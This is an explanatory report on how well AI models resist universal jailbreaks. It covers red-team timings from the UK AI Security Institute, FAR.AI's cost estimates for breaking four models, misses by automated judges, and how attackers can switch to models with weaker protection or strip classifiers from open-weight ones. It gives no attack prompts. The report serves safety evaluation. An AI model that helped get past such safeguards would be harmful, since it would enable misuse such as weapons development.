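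Anthropic assumes that someone building a weapon would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. In 2025 it expected an effective, publicly known universal jailbreak to be available on at most 10 to 20% of days. Over a sixty-day project, that could still allow six to twelve days of access, which might be enough for someone who saved up their questions. Anthropic acknowledges that its protection is weaker if a short period of help is enough.

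The time experts need to break a model has risen sharply in some cases. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading models released six months apart. The institute's testers needed 10 minutes to get past the first model's safeguards against biological misuse, using a publicly known weakness. Getting past the second model's took over 7 hours and a new universal jailbreak. Still, the institute had found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested by then.

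Results from 2026 continue the trend less clearly. CNAS reports that in April the institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes testers getting hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot in about the same time. For Fable 5, the institute developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer agent tasks within days. Anthropic said at the end of June, however, that nobody had found a universal one. The tests covered different subjects and attack tools have improved, so these times don't show that safeguards stopped getting better.

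Protection also varies by subject. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) puts the time needed to get past it at about five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. Protection depends little on a model's general capability, which explained less than 10% of the variation in resistance to attack in data from Gray Swan's 2025 competition.

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, measures resistance to jailbreaks in dollars. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes a program that combined parts of known jailbreaks and tried several hundred thousand prompts on four models. An attack counted as universal if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a domain.

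| Model | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | under $300 |
| Claude Fable 5 | none found, probably over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none found, probably over $14,000 |

These estimates cover only known techniques and apply to an attacker using FAR.AI's program. A skilled person could do better. Some models may also be weaker than they look, because the automated judge can miss harmful replies. The technical report *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) found that the judge missed 21 of 85 harmful replies from Gemini 3.1 Pro in a check against human labels.

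An attacker who lacks the resources to break Fable 5 can switch to Grok 4.5 or to an open-weight model. Anyone can remove the added classifiers from an open-weight model, and the developer can't repair copies that people have already downloaded. Strong safeguards on the most capable models can still delay misuse, giving governments and others time to prepare. The UK AI Security Institute calls this delay an "adaptation buffer". It lasts only until an equally capable model becomes available with weaker protection.
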